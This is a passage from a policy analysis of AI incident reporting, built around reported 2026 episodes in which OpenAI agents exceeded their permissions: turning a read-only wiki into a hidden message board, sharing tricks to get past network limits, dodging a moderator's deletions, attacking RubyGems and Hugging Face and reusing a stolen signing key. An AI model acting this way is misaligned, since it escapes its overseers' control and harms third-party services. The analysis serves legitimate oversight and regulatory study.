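OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after matching the stolen credentials. Two other episodes began in May 2026, but the company's role in them became public only in September, when outside researchers described it. By most accounts, OpenAI reported the first, on a German-language wiki, to the European Commission. A week after the researchers published their findings, it had sent no report on the second, an attack on the software registry RubyGems, although that attack disrupted its victim far more.

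### Two months on a dormant wiki

The wiki agents had the harmless job of looking up information on the web and answering a series of timed questions. OpenAI meant them to read web pages but not edit them. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that the agents found a way to post through their read-only access and turned DSEwiki, a site for programmers, into a message board. DSEwiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade.

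Agents first tried to edit another public wiki on 11 May, and made their first successful edit to DSEwiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, when they began to address one another directly, sharing answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted a trick for getting past the network limits, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ so it would last longer. The researchers found roughly 18,000 posts.

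Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' activity almost entirely stopped the next day. Von Arx and her co-authors conclude that OpenAI discovered the board and intervened. The evidence is circumstantial, since a visit shows only that somebody opened the page, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

The researchers came across the wiki in late August and published their findings on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter reported the same day, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of it, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

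Mowshowitz (2026), in the sharply critical *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that OpenAI had already left the wiki out of its technical report of 26 August and its reply to a congressional letter on 31 August. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. That is a fair reason for omitting it from the technical report but a poor one for omitting it from the reply to Congress, because Representative Pat Ryan says he and a colleague had asked OpenAI specifically about similar cases.

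### The date the Commission would not give

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report on the wiki but would not say when it had done so, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

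Press accounts conflict on whether this report exists. Reuters, AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) and Nolan say it does, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's claim links to its own story about the "tick-box" warning, so the outlets may have understood the same remarks differently. The three accounts that attribute the confirmation to the Commission are better evidence than Euractiv's one passing sentence, but the Commission has not published the report.

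If the report exists, whether it was late depends largely on its date. Article 55's standard, "without undue delay", can't be applied without a starting date. The table applies the Code of Practice's limits, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for most other serious harm, to three dates on which OpenAI might have become aware of its agents' involvement. The middle date is only an example of what "weeks" could mean.

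| If OpenAI became aware on | Five days end on | Fifteen days end on |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June, when OpenAI-linked addresses first visited | 26 June | 6 July |
| 14 August, three weeks before the Reuters story | 19 August | 29 August |
| 4 September, when the researchers published | 9 September | 19 September |

A report sent on 5 September would have been prompt under the last row of the table but more than two months late under the first. Even if the Commission disclosed the filing date, outsiders couldn't judge whether the report was on time without knowing who at OpenAI understood what in June.

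In the first row, both deadlines fall before agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Von Arx doubts the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki, but that seems too optimistic about the effect of a report. The AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August, and OpenAI's responders saw agents exchanging messages on 27 June and let the test continue. A report would still have given someone outside the company a reason to ask questions while the problem was growing.

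### An event without a deadline

These deadlines apply only if the wiki was a serious incident, which it probably was not. Hennis (2026) goes through the Act's four harms in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* and finds that none clearly fits. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property.

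The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents, besides chatting, tried to exploit security flaws in the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, a description OpenAI disputed. The agents also shared ways to get past OpenAI's own restrictions, which might count as a cybersecurity breach on a wide reading of the Code. But a breach has to be "serious" to count, and it is hard to say what anyone lost. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the episode fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that it is unclear whether the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had put on the market.

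OpenAI reported the incident although it didn't have to. Hennis points to the assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing as one reason. OpenAI had also just told the public that the industry needed better standards for disclosure, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad that week. Neither reason would have given OpenAI much incentive to report if the researchers had never found the wiki.

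American law gives even less basis for a report. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He is very probably right about California's SB 53. The agents injured nobody. They did share tips for hiding their behaviour, but OpenAI could easily deny that cheating on web-lookup questions demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

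### How the label "misalignment" can stop a clock

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and compared it with cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face incident under a conventional security response plan.

Companies handle an event differently depending on whether they label it a security incident or a research finding. A security incident normally gets a case file, a record of who learned what and when, and a lawyer who checks whether the company must notify anyone. A research finding goes to researchers, who study it and publish when they have results. If nobody asks whether the event is a serious incident, the company may never conclude that it has to report it.

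The company's label for the event has no legal force, because the duty to report depends on harm and awareness. But to show that the reporting period had started in June, a regulator would have to reconstruct what the company knew then from records that researchers kept for other purposes. There was also little public guidance on how OpenAI sorted such events. The Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI and found no information.

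A company can also avoid awkward classifications by limiting its investigation. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine the wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. Whoever is right, a reporting duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives the company an incentive to keep its inquiry narrow.

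The label is also not a good guide to danger. OpenAI could partly explain the Hugging Face attack by saying it had told the agents to hack something. The wiki agents worked together to get around their restrictions without any such instruction. The wiki incident is therefore more informative for a government that wants early warning than many events with a measurable loss.

### Two thousand packages at RubyGems

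RubyGems is the public registry where programmers share packages of code for the Ruby language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it. The registry's staff stopped new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. A member of its security team called the event a "major malicious attack". Security companies named the attack GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose, because the packages collected public information from British local government websites.

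Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) offered an explanation in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They believe that OpenAI agents were again doing web-lookup tasks and used an automated documentation service for Ruby packages to run their own code and fetch pages. The agents also tried to steal users' API keys, credentials that let software act for an account, through a flaw in the RubyGems server that was new at the time. The researchers do not know whether any theft succeeded. They had only the public packages and could not see the agents' reasoning.

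The attribution to OpenAI is strong. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the findings, was most persuaded by the packages' resemblance to the files that the wiki agents had retrieved, since OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and public information, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). This explanation covers the agents' tasks but not their methods. The company said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws, and on 15 September it was still investigating the researchers' report (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

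On 18 September, Euractiv reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The spokesperson also confirmed that the company had not submitted a formal incident report.

### Did OpenAI owe a report on RubyGems?

The case for a report is stronger for RubyGems than for the wiki. The agents ran code on someone else's service and disrupted a registry that programmers were using. An attack that closes a registry to new users for four days is a good candidate for a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code, if the phrase means what it appears to mean. OpenAI also did not need to be certain of its model's role, because the Code requires only reasonable suspicion.

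On the other side, the Code cannot easily extend the Act, and the Act requires one of four harms. The registry recovered within days, so even if it counts as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible. The data the agents are known to have collected was public. Stolen keys could change the answer, especially if they exposed personal data of people in the EU, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the agents obtained any keys. The provision on suspicion does not help much here, since it concerns whether the model caused a harm rather than whether a harm occurred.

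Whether OpenAI missed a deadline also depends on when it learned of its agents' role. If it first learned from the researchers on 11 September, the five-day limit passed on 16 September, but the 15-day limit ran until 26 September. In that case, when the Commission confirmed that it had no report, OpenAI was late only if the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach. If its staff had made the connection earlier, both limits may have passed in the summer.

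OpenAI probably should have reported RubyGems under the Code it signed, but a breach of the Act would be much harder to prove. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. That would explain why it did not report RubyGems, but not why it reported the less damaging wiki incident. OpenAI may have thought a formal report unnecessary once the AI Office had read the news and called, but a report must include the chain of events and the company's corrective measures, which a news story does not give the Office.

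No later report on RubyGems is publicly known as of 6 December 2026, and the Commission has not announced a finding on either episode. The information requests that became public in October concerned Hugging Face and Anthropic's three intrusions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. When the Commission followed up in November, it asked how many incidents the companies had had, so OpenAI may have had to address both episodes then. At the end of that month, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

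### The people who noticed

Outsiders saw both events while they were happening. The wiki's moderator was deleting agents' pages in June, and the RubyGems team reacted within a day. But neither could tell whose agents they were dealing with, and the RubyGems team had no particular reason to suspect that an AI company was involved. To them it was a cyberattack, and the AI reporting laws don't require victims to report.

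Volunteers did much of the later investigation. Within hours of the wiki report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). He was also the first to spot the likely agent uploads at RubyGems. By 9 September, researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and AI firms' own disclosures, and treats this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws.

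OpenAI could have searched as the volunteers did. Hennis points out that the Code's list of monitoring methods includes watching public forums for patterns of use, though signatories only have to consider it. The researchers say OpenAI did not tell RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison thinks that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after Hugging Face and the wiki, or it knew and chose not to say. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would never start in the first case, and may have started in the second without any authority knowing.

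The researchers were also lucky that about half of the wiki accounts and hundreds of the packages had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. If the agents had picked random names, the RubyGems attack might still look like an unexplained spam campaign.

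## Deadlines in days against incidents that move in minutes or hours

Outside researchers attributed the May 2026 attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents about four months after it happened. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role only then, the longest reporting deadline in the EU's Code of Practice would have added 15 days to a delay of about 120. Shorter deadlines can speed up incident reports, but they affect only part of the time a government takes to respond.

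### Four parts of the delay

The delay between the start of an incident and a government's first action is a sum:

T = D + C + R + V

- *D* is detection, the time until somebody at the company notices that something is wrong.
- *C* is classification, the time until the company knows enough for the legal clock to start. It may have to work out that its own model was responsible and that the event fits the law's definition.
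- *R* is reporting, the time from the start of the clock until the company files.
- *V* is official review, the time from filing until a government acts.

| Part | Limit in the EU and state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Detection | None |
| Classification | None in days, though New York and Illinois start the clock once the facts support a reasonable belief |
| Reporting | From 24 hours to 15 days where the rules give a number |
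| Official review | Seven days under Article 73, none elsewhere |

D and C can be as long as the company takes, so the total has no upper limit, however short the deadline. A shorter deadline can even lengthen the time before it starts to run, because a company that gets 72 hours to write a report, rather than 15 days, has more reason to take longer to decide that there is something to report.

### The sum for Hugging Face

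OpenAI's agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. The calculation below counts whole days from that time.

| Part | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 July, first command on the servers | 19 July, alert at OpenAI | 8 |
| Classification | 19 July | 20 July, OpenAI connects the alert to Hugging Face | 1 |
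| Reporting | 20 July | 21 July, public disclosure | 1 |
| Official review | 21 July | 24 August, Alabama's subpoena | 34 |
| Total | | | 44 |

Two of these choices are debatable. The public disclosure stands in for a report because the date OpenAI told the EU's AI Office is not public. The subpoena is one of the first compulsory steps with a known date, but California's legislators questioned the company on 10 August. Counting that as the first action would shorten the total to 30 days. If only an order to stop something counts, the review never ended, because no government is known to have issued one.

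On any of these counts, the attack was over long before a government could have acted on a report. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before the alert at OpenAI. A shorter legal deadline would have made no difference, since OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. Better detection would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than nine days earlier.

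The next table shows when four common deadlines would have expired, depending on when OpenAI became aware of the incident.

| Assumed date of awareness in 2026 | 2 days | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, around when a team saw an agent with forbidden internet access | 28 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, first security alert | 29 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
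| 5 July, responders find that agents had controlled Artifactory | 7 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 16 July, Hugging Face discloses the attack | 18 July | 19 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| 20 July, OpenAI makes the connection | 22 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

These dates are illustrations and do not show that OpenAI missed a deadline. Not every deadline applied. The two-day limit is mainly for critical infrastructure, the 72-hour state laws do not take effect until 2027, and Cal OES thought the attack fell outside California's reporting duty.

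The assumed dates also favor a regulator. On 16 July OpenAI could read that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. The date of OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, while OpenAI's own report gives 17 July.

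In the row for 26 May, even the 15-day deadline expires a month before the breach. On the evening of 26 May, agents in unrelated research used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to write files to the platform, then built a relay there that gave them access to the wider internet. This all took about an hour. OpenAI has found no evidence that it led to the July attack. But whether or not any law required a report, an official who heard about it in early June could have asked why the company's agents were using other people's credentials and what would stop them from doing it again.

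In the row for 16 July, every deadline expires after the attack ended, so the starting date matters more than whether companies have two days or 15. This is a good reason to start the deadline at "reasonable belief", as New York and Illinois do, rather than at a company's conclusion. However, the events of May would not have counted as an incident under either state's law.

### How fast the damage happens

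Financial markets had fast automated failures long before AI agents did. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). US regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) concluded that one trader's algorithm had triggered the crash. The algorithm sold 75,000 futures contracts within 20 minutes, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

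No official had time to intervene. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September, almost five months after a crash that lasted minutes.

On 1 August 2012, a technician's failure to install new software on one of eight servers at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, caused an old function on that server to begin sending orders when the market opened. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The SEC also found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts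 and staff generally did not read them. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the losses grow faster.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 began when the security company sent a faulty update to Windows computers. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many had to be repaired by hand, which disrupted airlines and hospitals for days. Although the harm spread in about an hour, emergency officials still had plenty to do after CrowdStrike withdrew the update.

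Recent attacks that use AI have similar timings:

- In Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, researchers at the security company Sysdig describe an attacker who went from stolen credentials to control of an administrator's account in eight minutes, in November 2025.
- In a ransomware attack that Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reconstructs, agents got through a company's defences in under 10 hours. Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, puts the same work at about two weeks for human operators.
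- In June 2026, an agent carrying out another ransomware attack hit an error, diagnosed it and sent a corrected program 31 seconds later, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.
- At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in one isolated part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

These attacks may not be typical. Security companies sell protection against them, so they have a reason to publicise the most dramatic ones. Sysdig also inferred the use of AI in the 2025 attack partly from the attacker's code, which referred to a software repository that does not exist. But TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* also reports fast attacks across a broader set of cases. The average "breakout time", which is how long intruders take to move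 from the first machine they enter to others, was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds.

| Event | Time | How many times it fits into 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials to administrator access, 2025 | 8 minutes | 540 |
| Selling by the Flash Crash algorithm | 20 minutes | 216 |
| Average breakout time | 29 minutes | 149 |
| Knight Capital's faulty trading | 45 minutes | 96 |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update | 78 minutes | 55 |
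| Ransomware intrusion described by Unit 42 | Under 10 hours | At least 7 |
| Spread across Hugging Face's clusters | Under 13 hours | At least 5 |

Even a 24-hour deadline is longer than any time in the table. In the criminal attacks, a person chose the victim and set up the operation. The model's developer might not learn of such a crime for weeks, if ever, and its reporting clock would not start until it did.

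### Deadlines in finance and cybersecurity

Lawmakers in these fields have had longer to think about fast failures, and they generally ask for a first report sooner.

| Rule | First report | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU financial firms) | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | When the firm classifies the incident as major | Financial supervisor |
| NIS2 (EU essential services and others) | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Computer emergency team or other authority |
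| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure), not yet in effect | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief, or the payment | CISA |
| SEC rule of 2023 (listed companies) | Four business days | When the company decides that the incident is material | The public |

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, is the only one of these rules that sets a numerical time limit on classification. A bank must send the first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, so it can't leave the incident unclassified for a week. However, if it classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it still has four hours from classification to send the notice.

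NIS2 is unusual because it also covers how quickly officials must respond. The response team or authority must reply to the company without undue delay, "where possible within 24 hours" of the early warning. The reply must include initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on containing the incident. The AI Act's limit for national authorities is longer, at seven days, and the AI Office has no limit. Replying to a company is not an emergency response, but meeting the 24-hour target requires someone to read the warning within a day.

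The US rule for critical infrastructure is still unfinished. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) sets the two deadlines itself but leaves important questions of scope to a rule that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, must write (Covington, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

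Companies have contested the rule's scope, timelines and paperwork, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Their complaint about duplication has substance, though some of the opposition is ordinary resistance to regulation. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. More such rules are planned, including a 72-hour deadline for government contractors to report breaches, which Starks (2026) describes in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*.

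The SEC's deadline serves a different purpose, which is to inform investors about events that could affect a company's value. The clock therefore starts only when the company decides that an event is material, and it must decide "without unreasonable delay". A company that decided this on Thursday 16 July 2026 would have had until Wednesday 22 July, which is quick for a securities filing but slow for a warning about an emergency.

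New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines are in line with CIRCIA's, while California's 15 days is slow compared with every deadline in the table. None of these deadlines is short enough for a report to interrupt an incident like Knight's, since even DORA's four hours is more than five times the 45 minutes in which the firm lost its money.

### A short notice first, a full report later

When a deadline is early enough for the report to serve as a warning, the company usually can't explain the incident yet. Under *two-stage reporting*, the company first sends a short notice of what it knows, then explains the causes in a later report with its own deadline. Under NIS2, the early warning needs to state little more than whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries, and the 72-hour notification adds the detail. DORA works similarly, with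 a second report due 72 hours after the first and a final one a month later.

The EU's AI rules also let companies file an incomplete initial report and complete it later. California's and New York's rules make follow-up reports voluntary. The New York governor's signing memo, which appears in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, allowed a developer to describe the limits of what it knows about an incident if an unconnected third party had modified its model.

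Hugging Face's public statements in July 2026 show how the method can work, although no AI law required them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the company shut the agents out, reported that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, with a timeline, counts of the agents' actions and findings about customer content. Operators of similar platforms could have started checking their own systems after the first notice, 11 days before the reconstruction appeared.

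A first notice can also contain too little information to be useful. If it gives only a date and a one-sentence description, an official has to phone the company before doing anything else. Arnold and Llerena think policymakers needed to know, among other things, whether any of the harm from the attack was ongoing. A company can often answer that within hours, even when it does not know the cause, and the answer matters most to an official deciding whether to wake a minister.

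### Are there good reasons to wait?

The usual arguments for longer deadlines are that companies need time to establish the facts, that staff should be containing the incident rather than writing to regulators, and that early reports produce false alarms.

Waiting makes a report more accurate but not reliably right, which weakens the argument about facts. Hugging Face's later edits corrected the length of the attack and the description of some datasets, and on 30 July it corrected what it had written about the involvement of outside parties. If the company had waited 15 days after shutting the agents out, it would have published on 28 July and still got that last point wrong. Its notice of 16 July held up better because the company was open about what it had not yet checked. The danger of a false statement is greater when a form leaves no room for "unknown".

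A better reason for a later deadline is that it frees staff to contain the incident, especially during the first night. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require only a simple notice where quick reporting would interfere with containment, with a thorough report due after the event or when officials ask for one. This seems right, and it supports making the first report shorter rather than later.

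OpenAI's response suggests that a large company can contain an incident and notify outsiders at the same time. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The same day, they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies found that they were investigating the same incident. Contacting an outsider early was therefore part of the investigation and helped OpenAI classify the incident sooner. Earlier in the month, OpenAI had also reported a flaw in Artifactory to its maker, one day after finding the break-in. A smaller developer with three security engineers might struggle to keep that pace, but few small companies train models above the laws' thresholds.

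False alarms are the most serious objection. OpenAI's responders were wrong to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, but most alerts at a large company are probably harmless, and a government office that received all of them would soon stop reading carefully. Suppose five developers each sent 200 early notices a year and one notice in 100 concerned a real emergency. The office would receive 1,000 notices a year, about three a day, and ten would concern real emergencies. An official could easily read three a day, but after months of harmless notices might overlook an important one, much as 97 emails went unread at Knight.

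An early reporting deadline therefore needs a definition that excludes routine alerts, and companies can filter these out quickly when they want to. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders paged about a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing an experiment is easier than notifying a government, and responders may not follow the procedure when they are busy. Still, a company that can decide within 30 minutes whether to pause its own work could decide within a day whether to send the government a short notice about the alert.

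### When a report within days still helps

Only automatic controls or people already on duty can limit the damage from an incident that lasts 45 minutes, so a report can only help with later incidents. Five weeks after the Flash Crash, and well before the final findings, the SEC approved a trial of automatic pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too sharply. The reporting deadlines in AI law are short enough for reports to inform new safeguards on a similar timescale.

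Deadlines in days are also fast enough for problems that build up slowly. On 26 May, agents at OpenAI were already getting around their internet restrictions, 46 days before the first command on Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have been short enough if the law had treated the early events as reportable and somebody at the company had recognised them.

Some incidents recur because the first response missed something. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen on 13 July and left in Artifactory's storage, along with code for forging credentials. They used the key to make themselves administrators again, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A report within five days of the theft might have led outside experts to ask whether OpenAI had replaced its keys, but the company did not know about the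 theft in time to send one.

A report within days can help most when the same weakness exists in many places. The June ransomware attack exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that already had a 2025 entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Other organisations running the tool had time to fix it, and a warning about one attack can persuade them to do so. When CISA revised its incident reporting form in November, Chris Butera, a senior official at the agency, gave this reason for collecting cyber incident reports: "one organization's detection is another's protection." The agency can compare reports, recognise a campaign in what looked like separate events and warn likely targets.

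OpenAI's disclosure had such an effect without any agency's help, prompting the log search in which Anthropic found its own three intrusions. A confidential report to Cal OES would have done so only if an official had passed the warning on.

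## From the receiving authority to those who can declare an emergency

A confidential report can start an emergency response only if it reaches someone who can order one. Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent escapes its developer's control and spreads through hospital networks in California, New York and Germany. It changes the settings of drug pumps and seriously injures patients in all three places. The agent runs on a frontier model that is on sale in the EU, so the developer has to report the incident in each jurisdiction. It files with Cal OES, New York's DFS office and the EU's AI Office on the same morning. The next steps depend on what each office must do with the report and what it may do.

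### California: a short path with a gap in it

| Step in California | Status in law |
|---|---|
| Cal OES reviews the report | Required, with no deadline |
| Cal OES sends the report to the governor | Permitted |
| Cal OES's cybersecurity centre warns others about the attack | Required, under a separate law |
| The governor proclaims a state of emergency | Permitted |
| The governor asks the president for federal help | Permitted |

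The report could stop at the second step, because passing it on is optional. Passing on reports from company whistleblowers is also optional, according to the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces. The only incident information Cal OES must send the governor is its anonymised yearly summary. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to sort urgent reports from routine ones among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

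Cal OES is the governor's own emergency office, so in practice a report it receives is already close to the person who can declare an emergency. Under California's *Government Code section 8588*, the Cal OES director can proclaim a state of emergency in the governor's name if the governor is inaccessible. The governor must ratify or end the proclamation as soon as they can be reached.

The duty to warn comes from the law that set up the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the SB 53 portal. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the centre "shall provide warnings of cyberattacks to government agencies and nongovernmental partners". SB 53 does not list hospitals or counties among those who may receive a developer's report, so the centre would presumably describe the attack to them and keep the report confidential. This duty helps in the hospital example, but it covers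 only cyberattacks, so it would not apply if a model had helped somebody make a pathogen.

### Does an AI incident fit California's definition of an emergency?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 468* (2022) contains the current definition of a state of emergency, which requires "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril" to people and property within the state. The conditions must also be, or be likely to become, beyond the control of any single city or county.

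The definition's requirement about the cause of the disaster is easy to meet. Its list of causes includes cyberterrorism, the subject of *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018), but does not define it. The word normally implies a person with a political motive, which an AI agent that breaks into hospitals while pursuing some other goal would lack. That should rarely matter, because the list ends with "other conditions" and excludes only labour disputes and war, which has its own category.

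The scale requirement is harder to meet. The conditions must "require the combined forces of a mutual aid region or regions to combat", and a mutual aid region is a group of counties that lend one another staff and equipment. Borrowed fire crews can move patients between hospitals but cannot remove an AI agent from a server, so the definition fits an AI incident much better once it has physical effects over a wide area. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have qualified, because two companies ended it without any county's help.

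Under Government Code section 8625, the governor must also either receive a request from a city or county or find that local authority is inadequate. The governor may act for an area that is only "likely to be affected", whereas California's AI reporting law mostly covers harm that has already happened.

The usual route to a proclamation suits fires and floods. Cal OES's *Proclamation Process* describes how a city or county proclaims a local emergency and sends the state an estimate of the damage. When a local government asks for money, state officials consider factors such as the number of destroyed homes, insurance coverage and the cost per resident. The guide's definition of a local emergency omits cyberterrorism, which the current statute includes. Governors can skip these steps if they already know about an AI incident, but otherwise they will probably first hear of it from the places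 where people are getting hurt.

A proclamation brings far more power than SB 53 does. *Government Code section 8627* gives the governor "complete authority" over state agencies and, within the designated area, all of the state's police power, which is its general authority to protect health and safety. SCOCAblog's *It's time to amend the Emergency Services Act* adds that the governor can suspend regulatory statutes that hinder the emergency response, commandeer private property and redirect unspent funds. A governor could plausibly use these powers to make a Californian data centre disconnect a model, but the company might challenge the order in court, and the powers would not extend to servers in Nevada.

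Federal disaster aid would do more to help the patients than to stop the agent. Cal OES's guide lists debris removal, temporary housing, medicine and food as forms of aid. The governor must ask for an emergency declaration within five days of the need becoming apparent, and no more than 30 days after the incident.

California has one fully automatic emergency trigger, and it applies only to war. A "state of war emergency" exists as soon as the state receives a federal warning that an enemy attack is probable or imminent, with or without a proclamation. No report about an AI incident automatically creates a state of emergency.

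### New York: a financial regulator with a seat at the table

| Step in New York | Status in law |
|---|---|
| The DFS office reviews the report | Required, with no deadline |
| The office considers sending it to the attorney general | Required |
| The office sends it to the state's emergency managers | Permitted |
| The emergency managers' commission demands it from DFS | Permitted |
| The governor declares a disaster emergency | Required, once the governor finds that the conditions exist |
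| The governor asks for federal help | Required, once the governor finds that the state cannot cope |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the DFS office to report to the superintendent of financial services, who runs the wider department. It does not mention the governor's disaster powers or any emergency or cyber agency.

A different law provides the link to the emergency system. The New York State Legislature's *Disaster preparedness commission established; meetings; powers and duties* makes the superintendent a member of the Disaster Preparedness Commission, which directs the state's operations after the governor declares a disaster. The commissioner of homeland security and emergency services chairs the commission, and the state police and the state's information technology office also have seats. The superintendent therefore already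 serves with the people who would need to know about the hospital attack.

Membership does not oblige the superintendent to tell them, however. The commission can obtain any information it needs from any state agency, but it would first have to know that a confidential report existed. It is required to meet only twice a year, although the chair can call other meetings. The first version of the RAISE Act sent reports straight to the state's emergency managers, as Illinois's law still does.

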